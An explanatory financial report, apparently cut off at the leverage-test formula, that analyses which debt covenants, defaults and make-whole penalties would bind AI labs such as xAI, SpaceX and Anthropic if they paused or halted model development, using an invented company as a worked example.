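# Direct borrowing by frontier AI labs, and which loan terms would bind a lab that halted development

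## How loans restrict a borrower, and what halting development means

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, raised most of their early money by selling shares. Several now also have debts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sold bonds and took out loans in 2025, and it rents chips that a separate company bought with borrowed money. OpenAI and Anthropic have turned to banks for credit lines. Each debt has a contract in which the borrower promises to pay on certain dates and, usually, to do or avoid certain things until it has repaid. If a lab with debts stopped developing new models, which contract terms would it break, and when?

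The question is now practical. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics organized by the Center for AI Safety faulted it for this in November. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A lab that accepted such limits might have to halt development for months while its lenders still expected payment.

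Halting development can mean two things. In a training pause, the lab stops training more capable models but keeps selling the ones it has. In a full halt, it also withdraws its models from sale, which ends its revenue from them.

For a lender, a pause and a full halt differ mostly in when the lab loses revenue. A pause lowers training spending at once, while revenue falls later, as customers leave for rivals' newer models. For some months, the lab therefore has more cash for interest than before. If all labs paused together, customers would have no newer models to switch to, and revenue might last much longer. A full halt ends revenue on the first day, but the lab still owes salaries, chip rent and interest. Even a pause may save less than the training budget suggests, because labs commit to renting computing power years ahead and owe the rent even if they stop using the chips. Mowshowitz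 puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion.

### An invented company and its debts

Larkfield is an invented company that sells access to one language model. Each quarter it earns $25 million in revenue and spends $15 million on running costs, including $6 million to train the next model. The remaining $10 million is its quarterly EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), a rough measure of what a business earns before it pays its lenders. Larkfield has $20 million in the bank. It owes $100 million at 8% interest, or $2 million a quarter, and no principal is due for five years.

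Of that debt, $60 million is in notes, which are bonds that Larkfield sold to investors at a fixed rate and must repay in full on one date. The other $40 million is a term loan, which a group of banks paid out once. Rates on term loans usually float at a margin over SOFR, the US benchmark overnight rate, so Larkfield's steady 8% is a simplification. The company also has a $20 million revolving credit facility, or revolver, which is a bank credit line that it can draw, repay and draw again until the line expires. It has drawn nothing so far and pays the banks a small fee on the unused amount. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that now owns xAI, pays at most 0.11% a year on the unused part of its own revolver, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Larkfield has no bridge loan, which is a short-term loan that the borrower plans to repay by selling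 bonds or shares later.

The banks that made the term loan are secured lenders. They have a claim on Larkfield's chips and can take and sell them if the company fails to pay. If the chips sell for only $25 million, the banks are still owed $15 million, and for that sum they rank equally with the noteholders, who are unsecured and have no claim on any particular asset. Larkfield could instead have used a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns particular assets and owes the debt that paid for them. The SPV would own the chips, Larkfield would pay it rent, and the SPV's lenders would depend on that rent for repayment.

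Both of Larkfield's contracts contain covenants, which are promises to do something, to refrain from something, or to keep a financial figure within a limit. One common figure is the leverage ratio, or debt (often minus some cash) divided by EBITDA. Larkfield's is (100 − 20) / 40, or 2.0. Definitions vary by contract. SpaceX, for instance, could subtract only 85% of its unrestricted cash under the bridge loan it signed in March 2026.

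The term loan carries a maintenance covenant, a test that the borrower must pass at regular dates. Larkfield's ratio must be no higher than 4.0 at the end of every quarter. The notes carry an incurrence covenant, which applies only when the borrower takes a specified action. Larkfield may not take on new debt while its ratio is above 4.0, but if it never borrows again, the covenant never applies, however high the ratio gets. A company can therefore break a maintenance covenant without doing anything, so this is the first kind of financial test to look for when a lab halts development.

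The table shows two hypothetical cases for Larkfield, both starting on January 1, in millions of dollars. In the first, Larkfield begins a full halt and cuts its running costs to $5 million a quarter. In the second, it begins a training pause, saves the $6 million, and keeps all its revenue for six months, after which its quarterly revenue falls by $4 million each quarter. EBITDA is counted over the past four quarters, as is common.

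| Quarter-end | Pause: EBITDA | Pause: cash | Pause: ratio | Full halt: EBITDA | Full halt: cash | Full halt: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 46 | 34 | 1.4 | 25 | 13 | 3.5 |
| June | 52 | 48 | 1.0 | 10 | 6 | 9.4 (breach) |
| September | 54 | 58 | 0.8 | −5 | none left | no meaningful ratio |
| December | 52 | 64 | 0.7 | | | |
| March, year 2 | 40 | 66 | 0.9 | | | |
| June, year 2 | 24 | 64 | 1.5 | | | |
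| September, year 2 | 8 | 58 | 5.3 (breach) | | | |

In the full halt, Larkfield passes its March test because three good quarters still count, then fails in June. In the pause, the ratio improves for a year, and Larkfield doesn't breach the test until 21 months after the start. By then it holds $58 million, enough to repay the whole term loan, which would end the test. That result depends on how fast customers leave, and a real lab's customers might leave much faster. Larkfield also starts with positive EBITDA. A lab that spends more than it earns has no positive EBITDA to use in the ratio, so its lenders may require a minimum level of revenue or cash instead.

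### From breach to acceleration

How long a borrower has to fix a breach depends on which promise it broke. The *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement* (2026), the contract for SpaceX's $20 billion bridge loan, is a recent example. A missed repayment of principal was immediately an event of default, a listed event that lets lenders demand early repayment or use other remedies. SpaceX had five business days for interest and most fees, and fifteen for late accounts. For most other promises, it had thirty days after a lender, or the bank acting as the lenders' agent, sent written notice. A leverage ratio above the limit at a quarter's end was an event of default at once, as was any breach of the limits on pledging assets and on selling or shutting down businesses.

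Larkfield's term loan works the same way, so in the full halt its event of default dates from June 30. The company sees the figure in July, when it closes its books. Loan contracts commonly require a borrower to report defaults promptly and to send a signed certificate of its ratios with each quarter's accounts, so the banks know by mid-August at the latest. Banks usually lend under a revolver only while no default exists, so Larkfield, with $6 million left, cannot draw the $20 million it arranged for bad times. It could have drawn the money in January, before any breach.

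At this point Larkfield still owes only its normal payments. An event of default lets the lenders choose whether to act. Under the *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement*, that choice belonged to the "Required Lenders", who in most contracts are the holders of more than half the debt. At their request, the agent could cancel any money not yet lent, declare the whole loan and its interest due immediately (called acceleration), and pursue the lenders' other rights. If they request nothing, the loan continues. Bankruptcy is the usual exception, because most US loan contracts make the debt due automatically when the borrower files.

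Lenders can also grant a waiver, an agreement not to act on a breach. Larkfield owes its banks $40 million, and they can expect $25 million from the chips. If the company plans to resume sales in the autumn, the banks may well prefer to wait and charge a fee and a higher interest rate for waiting. Lawyers draft such agreements narrowly. The *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Waiver*, in the Law Insider contract library, describes its waiver as a one-time matter and reserves the lenders' other rights. Strong borrowers also need waivers. SpaceX disclosed that the banks behind its revolver waived "certain specified defaults" in March 2026, the same month that other loan agreements gave it access to $20 billion.

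If Larkfield's banks refuse and accelerate, it owes them $40 million immediately and has almost no cash. The notes have a cross-default clause, which makes a default on another debt an event of default on the notes. The noteholders had no ratio to enforce, but now they can demand their $60 million as well. Many notes have a slower version of the clause, which gives holders this right only after the other lenders have accelerated. Acceleration would come about eight months after the start of Larkfield's full halt, allowing a few weeks for talks with the banks. Larkfield might miss an interest payment at around the same time.

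### Who owes what in December 2026

xAI no longer borrows on its own credit. SpaceX acquired it with effect from February 2, 2026, and used the bridge loan to pay off the debts of xAI and of X, the social network that xAI had bought the year before. The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs* put those debts at $17.5 billion. Lenders now look to SpaceX for their money, and SpaceX has other businesses to pay them from. In 2025 its Connectivity segment, which includes the Starlink satellite internet service, had adjusted EBITDA of $7.2 billion, while the AI segment's figure was minus $1.2 billion.

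SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026) set out a plan to repay the bridge loan in full from new notes, and a day later, on June 23, SpaceX (2026) priced $25 billion of them. The Next Web also counted $9 billion of "other financings" in the company's filing. Some of these were failed sale-leasebacks of AI equipment. In these deals, a company sells equipment and rents it back, but accountants treat the deal as a loan because control of the equipment never passed to the buyer. In the autumn, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026) described renewed talks over the pricing of a proposed $40 billion financing for Nvidia chips.

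Most of the figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's bank credit lines come from the press. OpenAI had an undrawn credit line of more than $5 billion in August, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic may expand credit facility beyond 10 bn ahead of IPO*. Bank of America had made its first loan to OpenAI a month earlier, a $520 million credit line, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic was finalizing a $15 billion revolving credit line in September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s IPO is now expected to begin marketing in mid-October*.

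Anthropic also borrows by issuing notes in place of rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agreement, which the company filed with its prospectus. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from the chip designer Broadcom, and the notes cover the quarterly fees, up to a total of $42 billion. Anthropic receives no cash for the notes. Interest is added to the principal each quarter instead of being paid in cash, so $1 billion of notes at 9% grows to about $1.09 billion in a year. Notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. A lab that had stopped selling would pay no cash interest on a debt like this before maturity, but it would then owe the principal and all the accumulated interest at once.

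Outside lenders can also finance the chips a lab rents. In May, Reuters' *Apollo, Blackstone work on $36 billion debt deal for Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the two firms were gathering investors for debt to buy Google's custom chips, which Anthropic would lease. Broadcom was to backstop payments on the largest portions of the debt.

| Borrower | Instrument | Size | Secured? | Drawn? | Source |
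|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Notes due 2031 to 2056 | $25 billion | No | Yes | Company announcement (SpaceX) |
| SpaceX | Revolver, to May 2031 | $5 billion | No | No, as of March 31, when the limit was $1.5 billion | Filing (SpaceX) |
| SpaceX | Other financings, partly for AI equipment | $9 billion | Unclear | Yes | Press, from a filing (The Next Web) |
| SpaceX or a vehicle | Proposed financing for Nvidia chips | $40 billion | Yes, on chips | Still a proposal on October 24 | Press (EconoTimes) |
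| OpenAI | Revolver | Over $5 billion | Unclear | No, as of August | Press (Outlook Business) |
| Anthropic | Revolver | $15 billion | Unclear | Near signing in September | Press (Outlook Business) |
| Anthropic | Notes to Broadcom in place of chip rent | Up to $42 billion | Unclear | As rent falls due | Press, from a filing (Rijo) |
| Buyer of chips for Anthropic | Debt to buy Google chips | About $36 billion | Unclear | Planned in May | Press (Reuters) |

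A default on an undrawn revolver does the borrower little harm at first. The banks have no loan to call in, so they can only cancel the line, and a lab that has just stopped paying for training may not need it. A borrower with enough cash can also repay drawn debts. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports cash and equivalents of $51.3 billion on September 30, about twice the face value of the notes, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand at Anthropic. Larkfield got into trouble within months because it had so little cash. But SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on capital projects in the third quarter alone, so its cash on the day of a halt would depend heavily on how long it kept building first.

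## xAI's secured notes and loans of 2025

xAI was short of cash when it borrowed in its own name. Of the $14 billion it had raised since 2023, about $4 billion remained in the first quarter of 2025, and the company expected to use up nearly all of that in the second, according to Bloomberg figures in TechSpot. Arroyo and Shah (2025), in *Can Morgan Stanley sell Musk AI firm debt if it's burning $1B*, put xAI's cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeded income, at $1 billion a month. Musk called such reports "nonsense". Yet potential creditors had seen projections of a $13 billion burn for 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal report behind 9fin's *Apollo in talks to lead $12bn private debt package*. Lenders to xAI could not have expected its sales to pay their interest any time soon.

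### The sale

Morgan Stanley launched the sale on June 2 and asked investors to commit by June 17, as Amodeo and Wagner (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI selling $5 billion in debt through Morgan Stanley*. The package consisted of $3 billion of senior secured notes and two $1 billion term loans, one fixed-rate and one floating-rate. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's xAI Seeks $5 Billion Via Morgan Stanley Amid Trump Rift* gives the floating-rate loan's opening price as 97 cents on the dollar. A lender who pays 97 cents earns interest on a full dollar and is repaid a full dollar, so the discount raises the return much as a higher rate would.

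Investors held out for better terms. Morgan Stanley had over $3.5 billion of orders at launch but only about $5 billion a week later, and it began approaching smaller lenders it had initially left out, according to Stocktwits' *Morgan Stanley Reportedly Widens Search For xAI Debt Buyers After Musk-Trump Rift*. Orders later reached about 1.5 times the debt on offer, while similar deals usually draw 2.5 to 3 times, people briefed on the sale told Reuters. Three bond investors said they had declined to buy the debt, and one of them noted that xAI had not made a profit and that the debt had no credit rating.

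*Musk's xAI extends deadline and ups yield on bonds following lukewarm demand* (Bautzer, 2025) reports that xAI was offering investors better terms on June 20, three days after the original deadline.

| Debt | Amount | Marketed terms | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior secured notes | $3 billion | About 12% | 12.5%, sold at full price |
| Fixed-rate term loan | $1 billion | About 12% | 12.5% |
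| Floating-rate term loan | $1 billion | SOFR plus 7 points, at 97 cents | SOFR plus 7.25 points, at 96 cents |

High-yield bonds, which are issued by companies with low credit ratings, yielded 7.6% on average at the time. To calm worries about its finances, xAI also decided to raise another $4.3 billion from shareholders and changed terms in the debt documents, according to *Elon Musk's xAI raises debt offering yield to close $5B deal* (2025). The article doesn't identify the changed terms, which could have included covenants.

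Morgan Stanley worked on a "best efforts" basis, meaning it promised to look for buyers but did not guarantee the amount or commit its own money. If too few investors had bought the debt, xAI would have received less. Banks had taken that risk themselves in 2022, when they lent $13 billion for Musk's purchase of Twitter (now X) and then could not sell the debt for two years. On June 30, 2025, Morgan Stanley announced that xAI had raised the $5 billion of debt and another $5 billion from selling shares, as Palyekar and Kaur reported. The bank called the debt oversubscribed, which is consistent with orders of 1.5 times the amount offered.

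### Borrowers, guarantors and collateral

X.AI LLC and X.AI Co Issuer Corp. issued the notes, according to *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the placement agents. SpaceX names X.AI Corp. and its subsidiary X.AI LLC as the companies that signed the loan contract. All three debts were due on June 30, 2030.

Five other subsidiaries guaranteed both the notes and the loans "jointly and severally", so lenders could demand the whole debt from any one of them. One guarantor, CTC Property, bought a million-square-foot site in Memphis for almost $80 million, according to the local broadcaster WREG. Another, MZX Tech, held xAI's 49.9% stake in a venture that supplies the data center with power. Lenders could not claim the building that houses Colossus 1, xAI's first data center, because it belonged to an affiliate of the property company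 Phoenix Investors, which later sold it to SpaceX for $185 million, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*.

SpaceX's debt disclosures don't list the collateral for xAI's borrowings. They describe the notes as "secured", and Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility* describes the loans as senior secured first-lien debt, which means the lenders had first claim on the pledged assets. Collateral in such deals usually covers nearly everything the borrowers and guarantors own, including equipment, intellectual property and shares in subsidiaries. The noteholders and lenders probably had claims of equal rank on it.

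The chips would then have been the main asset that lenders could sell. Musk said in May 2025 that Colossus had 200,000 of them. If xAI had owned and pledged them all, the $5 billion would have come to $25,000 a chip. A pause by xAI alone would hardly have changed the resale price, but a pause by every large lab could have cut it sharply, because the most likely buyers would have stopped expanding too. Lower prices alone would have put xAI in default only if its contracts set a minimum collateral value, and SpaceX mentions no such requirement.

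The contracts also let xAI decide how to use the money. Davis Polk says the loans were for working capital and general corporate purposes, and Amodeo and Wagner report the same purposes for the whole package. A lender that finances a single building can require the borrower to finish it, but these lenders apparently asked for no such promise, so xAI could have left its next data center unbuilt without misusing the loans.

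### The covenants

SpaceX reports that xAI was in compliance with the covenants of both contracts on December 31, 2025, but doesn't describe them. *Leveraged Finance 101*, by the law firm Simpson Thacher, sets out the usual covenants in high-yield notes. They limit dividends and investments, new debt and liens (lenders' claims on assets), asset sales, mergers and dealings with affiliated companies, none of which a lab does by stopping training.

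xAI was almost certainly not subject to a leverage-based maintenance covenant in 2025. SpaceX's AI segment, which combines xAI and X, had negative adjusted EBITDA that year. X had been profitable on this measure the year before, so xAI's own figure was probably lower still. xAI would have failed an ordinary leverage test, yet it was in compliance. SpaceX also describes the leverage test in the bridge loan that later repaid these debts, and it would have had reason to mention one here.

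Such a test is usually a demand of banks that provide a revolving credit line, and xAI had no ordinary one. It had a $150 million credit line backed by securities in a custodial account. In 2025 it borrowed nothing under that line and used it only for letters of credit, which are a bank's promises to pay someone else on the company's behalf.

The contracts may instead have required xAI to keep a minimum amount of cash, and the undisclosed changes of June 2025 could have added that requirement. xAI had $10 billion of new money from lenders and shareholders, so it would have had little trouble meeting the requirement at first.

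### X's older debt

xAI bought X in March 2025, three months before it borrowed, and X brought its own much larger debts from Musk's 2022 buyout. At the end of 2025 X owed $6.5 billion on one term loan, at SOFR plus 6.5 points, and $6.0 billion on another, at a fixed 9.5%. With SOFR at about 4%, the two cost roughly $1.25 billion a year, twice as much as xAI's package.

Both loans were secured on substantially all the assets of X and its subsidiaries. X guaranteed them, and SpaceX does not list any of xAI's operating subsidiaries as a guarantor. xAI's lenders had guarantees from the companies that held the AI business. The two groups of lenders had separate borrowers and separate collateral, although one holding company, X.AI Holdings, owned both businesses. A cross-default clause usually covers the borrower, its guarantors and its subsidiaries, but not a sister company, so a default on xAI's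 debt would probably not have triggered a default on X's loans, or vice versa.

The wording of SpaceX's prospectus makes the separation less certain. It names X.AI Corp. as a guarantor of the loans but "xAI" as a guarantor of the notes, and elsewhere it uses "xAI" to mean X.AI Holdings. If that wording is exact, the noteholders also had a claim on the company that owned X. They would still have ranked behind X's lenders for X's assets, because a parent company receives only what is left after its subsidiary's creditors are paid.

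X could not have paid xAI's interest in any case. Padbidri and Frumes write in *X Corp lender pushback against 1L doc amendment fizzles* that X reported EBITDA of $1.455 billion for 2024. Subtracting $1.25 billion of interest leaves about $200 million a year, before spending on equipment. X's first loan also contained a cash sweep, a clause that directs part of a borrower's spare cash to early repayment.

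Even so, X's lenders were lenient. In April 2025 X asked them to allow more debt with an equal claim on the same collateral. It offered no fee, although borrowers almost always pay for such a change. Padbidri and Frumes report that some lenders considered organizing against the request but gave up. One person said the lenders were confident because Musk considered X vital and "wouldn't give this up". xAI's lenders may have reasoned the same way. If so, a decision by Musk to stop developing AI would have removed that reason for confidence.

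### Interest and the cash burn

Interest on xAI's package comes to about $613 million a year, or $51 million a month. The $3 billion of notes pay interest at 12.5%, or $375 million a year. The fixed-rate loan adds $125 million a year, and the floating-rate loan adds about $113 million, at a rate of 11.25% with SOFR at 4%.

The annual interest was less than 5% of the $13 billion xAI was burning each year, or about seventeen days of spending. But it was more than xAI's expected revenue for all of 2025, which TechSpot gives as $500 million, so xAI needed investors' money to pay its lenders.

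Little principal fell due before 2030. Each term loan had shrunk from $1 billion to $995 million by the end of 2025, which fits the usual repayment of 0.25% a quarter. The notes required no repayment of principal until they matured.

### A training pause in late 2025

If xAI had stopped training new models on November 1, 2025, but kept selling its chatbot, Grok, no known covenant would have applied that day. The debt terms would first have mattered when interest came due, starting on January 15, 2026, for the notes and January 31 for the fixed-rate loan. Counting interest from June 30, 2025, the first payments come to about $203 million on the notes and $73 million on the loan. Notes commonly give a borrower thirty days to make up a missed interest payment, so the earliest default on the notes for non-payment would have come in mid-February.

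xAI would almost certainly have paid. If it began July with the $10 billion it had just raised and burned $1 billion a month, it had about $6 billion left on November 1. (This leaves out older cash and any shares sold in the meantime.) If the pause had cut its other net spending to $450 million a month, the money would have covered that and the interest for a year. At $50 million a month, it would have lasted five years, just past the debt's due date, but with nothing left to repay the $5 billion.

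SpaceX's AI segment spent $12.7 billion on capital projects in 2025 and recorded $5.1 billion of research and development costs. A pause would not have saved all of the research and development costs, because some of them were depreciation on chips that the company had already bought. It could have cut capital spending more deeply, but not at once. At the end of March 2026, SpaceX as a whole had received $10.6 billion of property and equipment that it had not yet paid for. If xAI had stopped ordering chips, it would still have owed its suppliers for those already delivered. It had also just begun to lease others through a vehicle set up by its investor Valor, and together these bills were far larger than the interest.

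The limits on asset sales might have mattered later, if xAI had tried to sell its idle chips. High-yield notes usually allow a borrower to sell assets at a fair price, but require it to reinvest the proceeds in the business or offer them to its lenders within about a year. A lab that has paused training has little reason to buy new equipment, so much of the money from the chips would probably have gone to reducing xAI's debt and would not have been available for salaries. The limits on investments and affiliate dealings could also have stopped xAI from moving cash to X or another of Musk's companies.

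### What a full halt would have changed

A full halt would also have cost xAI its $500 million of yearly revenue, or about $42 million a month. Losing revenue quickly put Larkfield, the invented company, in breach, but xAI was already burning $1 billion a month, so the loss would have increased its monthly cash burn by only about 4%. A modest cut in construction could have made up the difference. X's advertising would have continued, as would X's separate duty to pay its own lenders.

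The larger loss would have been access to new money. xAI raised $20 billion from shareholders in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026). Those shareholders were investing in future models, so xAI would have struggled to raise the money during a training pause, and struggled more if it had no product at all. Without selling new shares, it could have kept paying only as long as its November cash lasted.

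A full halt could also have caused a default before the cash ran out. Many loan contracts require yearly accounts in which the auditor expresses no serious doubt that the company can keep operating, and under some contracts, stopping business is itself a default. An auditor might well have doubted that a lab with no sales and $5 billion of debt could keep operating. It is not public whether xAI's contracts contained either clause, so this risk is inferred only from common practice.

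### Repayment in March 2026

xAI never had to test these limits. The debts that SpaceX took on with xAI and X put it in technical default on its own revolver, because they exceeded the amount that its subsidiaries could owe. Its banks waived that default on March 2, and the same day SpaceX repaid the loans of both companies with its bridge loan. It repaid xAI's notes on March 5. The total came to $18.9 billion, including $1.163 billion in early-repayment penalties.

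| Debt repaid | Principal | Penalty | Penalty as share of principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI notes | $3.0 billion | $518 million | 17.3% |
| xAI term loans | $2.0 billion | $221 million | 11.1% |
| X term loans | $12.5 billion | $425 million | 3.4% |

The penalty on X's loans follows from their stated terms. The floating-rate loan had no penalty, and the fixed-rate loan had one of 7.13%, or $425 million. The penalties on xAI's debts are harder to explain. SpaceX lists a repayment price of 106.25% for the notes before July 2027, which would have meant a penalty of only $188 million. But The Standard's *Elon Musk's X, xAI plan to repay US$17.5 billion in debt* cites a Bloomberg report that the price was near $1.17 on the dollar because investors had expected the notes to remain outstanding for at least two years.

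A make-whole clause would account for the gap. Such a clause requires a borrower that repays early to also pay most of the interest its lenders would have earned up to a set date. Suppose xAI could first repay the notes at 106.25% on July 15, 2027. By then the holder of a $100 note would have received three more interest payments of $6.25 and a final $106.25, for a total of $125. At a discount rate of about 4% a year, those payments were worth roughly $118.90 on March 5, 2026. About $1.70 of that was interest that had built up since January, which SpaceX paid separately. The remaining $117.20 is very close to the actual price. The loans probably had a similar clause, since their listed penalty of 3% would have come to only $60 million.

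For a lab that wanted to halt and repay its lenders early, the make-whole term would have been the most expensive in the contracts. A make-whole payment is highest soon after the borrowing, when the most interest is still to come. The same calculation puts the price of the notes at about $120 per $100 of principal at the end of October 2025. To repay the notes alone, xAI would have had to pay around $600 million more than it owed on them, at a time when it had perhaps $6 billion. Continuing to pay interest would have been cheaper for any pause shorter than about a year and a half.

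SpaceX had reason to pay the penalties because it could borrow at much lower rates. The refinancing roughly halved the two companies' combined interest bill, to about $900 million a year, according to The Next Web, so the savings would cover the penalties in about fifteen months. For xAI's part of the debt, eight months of interest and $739 million in penalties add up to about $1.15 billion, or 23% of the amount borrowed. The covenants of xAI's notes and loans ended with the repayment.

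## The SpaceX debt that replaced them, and its leverage test

SpaceX paid off the debts of xAI and X with an unsecured loan that cost about half as much in interest. It promised its banks that its leverage ratio would be no higher than 3.75 at the end of every quarter, a promise that xAI's lenders almost certainly lacked. SpaceX has since raised money to replace that loan too, but the same test applies to its revolver, which runs until 2031.

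### The bridge loan

After repaying the old lenders, SpaceX had about $1.1 billion of the $20 billion bridge loan of March 2, 2026 left for general corporate purposes. The interest rate was SOFR plus 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points, depending on SpaceX's credit rating. The effective rate at the end of March was 4.58%, according to The Next Web.

The loan was due on September 2, 2027. SpaceX could extend it twice, by three months each time, if it was not in default and paid 0.25% of the outstanding principal, or $50 million on the full amount. It also owed small fees if the loan was still outstanding after a year ($25 million) and after fifteen months ($50 million). SpaceX could repay at any time without a penalty. For a lab that wanted to halt and clear its debts, this loan would have been far cheaper to repay early than xAI's notes, which cost SpaceX 17% of their principal to retire early.

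Three subsidiaries guaranteed the loan jointly and severally: X Corp., X.AI LLC and CTC Property LLC, which bought the Memphis site. The guarantees meant that the banks ranked alongside the subsidiaries' own creditors instead of behind them. But the guarantors pledged no assets, so the banks could not simply have taken the chips after a default.

SpaceX also had to repay the banks with the net proceeds of certain new debts and, within six months of a stock market listing, with the proceeds of that listing, up to the amount of the loan. The listing closed on June 15 and raised about $85.7 billion before costs, according to SpaceX's *Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). So SpaceX would have had to repay the bridge loan by mid-December even if it had sold no bonds.

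Stopping training would not have breached most of the other covenants. They limited liens, borrowing by subsidiaries and changes in the nature of the business, and they barred SpaceX from selling Starlink or another material business to an outsider. Under the restriction on sales, SpaceX could have left its AI chips idle but might have needed the banks' consent to sell the whole AI business.

### The notes and the revolver

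The $25 billion of notes that SpaceX priced in June came in five parts, which SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) lists.

| Due | Amount | Interest rate | Interest a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7.0 billion | 5.350% | $375 million |
| 2033 | $6.0 billion | 5.650% | $339 million |
| 2036 | $6.0 billion | 5.875% | $353 million |
| 2046 | $2.5 billion | 6.600% | $165 million |
| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 6.650% | $233 million |

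Together the notes cost SpaceX about $1.46 billion a year in interest, an average rate of 5.9%. That is more than it paid on the bridge loan, but SpaceX owes no principal on the notes until 2031. All three large rating agencies classed the notes as investment grade, the category for borrowers they consider unlikely to default. *SpaceX kicks off its debut investment-grade bond sale* (Dina, 2026) gives the ratings as Baa1 from Moody's, BBB+ from Fitch and BBB from S&P.

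The notes are unsecured and rank equally with SpaceX's other ordinary debts. SpaceX sold them privately to large institutions and to investors outside the United States, without registering them with the US securities regulator. Its announcements describe the ranking and the interest but not the covenants. Those are in the indenture, the contract between SpaceX and the trustee who acts for the noteholders. Investment-grade indentures usually have no leverage test. They tend to restrict liens, some sale-and-leaseback deals and mergers, and to let holders sell their notes back at 101% of face value if a takeover leads to a rating below investment grade. If SpaceX's indenture follows that pattern, the noteholders could do nothing about a training pause as long as SpaceX paid the interest on time.

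The revolver is older than both. SpaceX signed it in February 2025 for $1.5 billion, and in May 2026 it raised the limit to $5 billion and moved the end date to May 19, 2031. The contract included the leverage test from the start. When SpaceX's banks granted the March waiver, they also rewrote some of the revolver's definitions and covenants to match the bridge loan. The May changes left the other terms unchanged, so the test still applies after the bridge loan ends.

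### How the October debt became a lease

On October 25, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had "closed" $40 billion of debt to buy AI chips. In a second post, he described the debt as mainly callable, meaning SpaceX could repay it early (MarketWatch, *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal*, 2026). *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an earlier Financial Times report of a plan for about $10 billion of bank loans and $30 billion of investment-grade debt.

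SpaceX had signed a binding commitment letter for a lease the day before Musk's post. The Express Tribune's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026) reports that an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo would buy the chips and servers and rent them to SpaceX for a little over five years. Each delivery would have its own rental schedule, starting in the first half of 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing.

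SpaceX signed the lease itself on December 1, on different terms. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) gives the details from a December 4 filing. The lessor, which owns the equipment and collects the rent, may buy up to $51.3 billion of it. SpaceX pays 15% of the price of each batch before the lessor buys it, then repays the other 85% over nineteen quarters at an average interest rate of about 8.28%.

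Press reports give three sizes for this deal, but the later two appear to describe the same borrowing. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*, put it at $44 billion in late November. A week later, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) gave a total of up to $51.3 billion and presented it as larger than the $44 billion. But 85% of $51.3 billion is $43.6 billion, close to the earlier figure, so $51.3 billion is probably the full price of the equipment, including the 15% that SpaceX pays itself.

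For a $1 billion batch of equipment, SpaceX would pay $150 million upfront and finance $850 million. Each quarter it would repay $44.7 million of principal. Interest would add $17.6 million in the first quarter and less than $1 million in the last, so the quarterly rent would fall from about $62 million to $46 million. If the lessor buys all $51.3 billion of equipment, the first full quarter's rent would be about $3.2 billion.

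This debt is, in substance, secured. SpaceX doesn't own the chips during the lease, so it can't pledge them, but the lessor can normally take them back if SpaceX stops paying. *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) described part of the planned debt as backed by some of the chips. The lessor also relies on SpaceX's promise to pay, as *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the lease as resting on SpaceX's credit. At the end of each schedule, SpaceX can buy the equipment for a nominal sum, so the arrangement works like a purchase in installments.

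The 15% payment protects the lessor against a fall in chip prices. After four quarterly payments on the $1 billion batch, SpaceX would still owe $671 million. If the chips had lost less than a third of their value by then, the lessor could sell them and recover the full amount owed. A halt by every large lab could cut prices by much more, and the lessor would then have to claim the shortfall from SpaceX.

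SpaceX can leave a lease early, as Musk's word "callable" suggests, but only by paying the outstanding balance plus a make-whole amount, according to Second Order by TKN. This is the kind of charge that made xAI's notes expensive to repay. A year into a fully used lease, the balance would be $34.4 billion, with about $5.7 billion of interest still to come. Leaving then might therefore cost several billion dollars on top of the balance.

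The table shows SpaceX's debts in early December 2026. Its entries on the notes' covenants and on the claim to the chips are inferences from common practice.

| Debt | Still in place? | Secured? | Leverage test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion bridge loan | Almost certainly repaid from the June notes | No | Yes, 3.75 |
| $5 billion revolver | Yes, to May 2031 | No | Yes, 3.75 |
| $25 billion of notes | Yes | No | Probably not |
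| About $9 billion of other financings | Probably | Unclear; some involve AI equipment | Not disclosed |
| Up to $43.6 billion of chip leases | Signed, with rent expected from 2027 | The lessor owns the chips | None disclosed |

### How the leverage test works

The test compares what SpaceX owes with what it earned over the past year:

(funded debt − 85% of unrestricted cash) ÷ EBITDA ≤ 3.75

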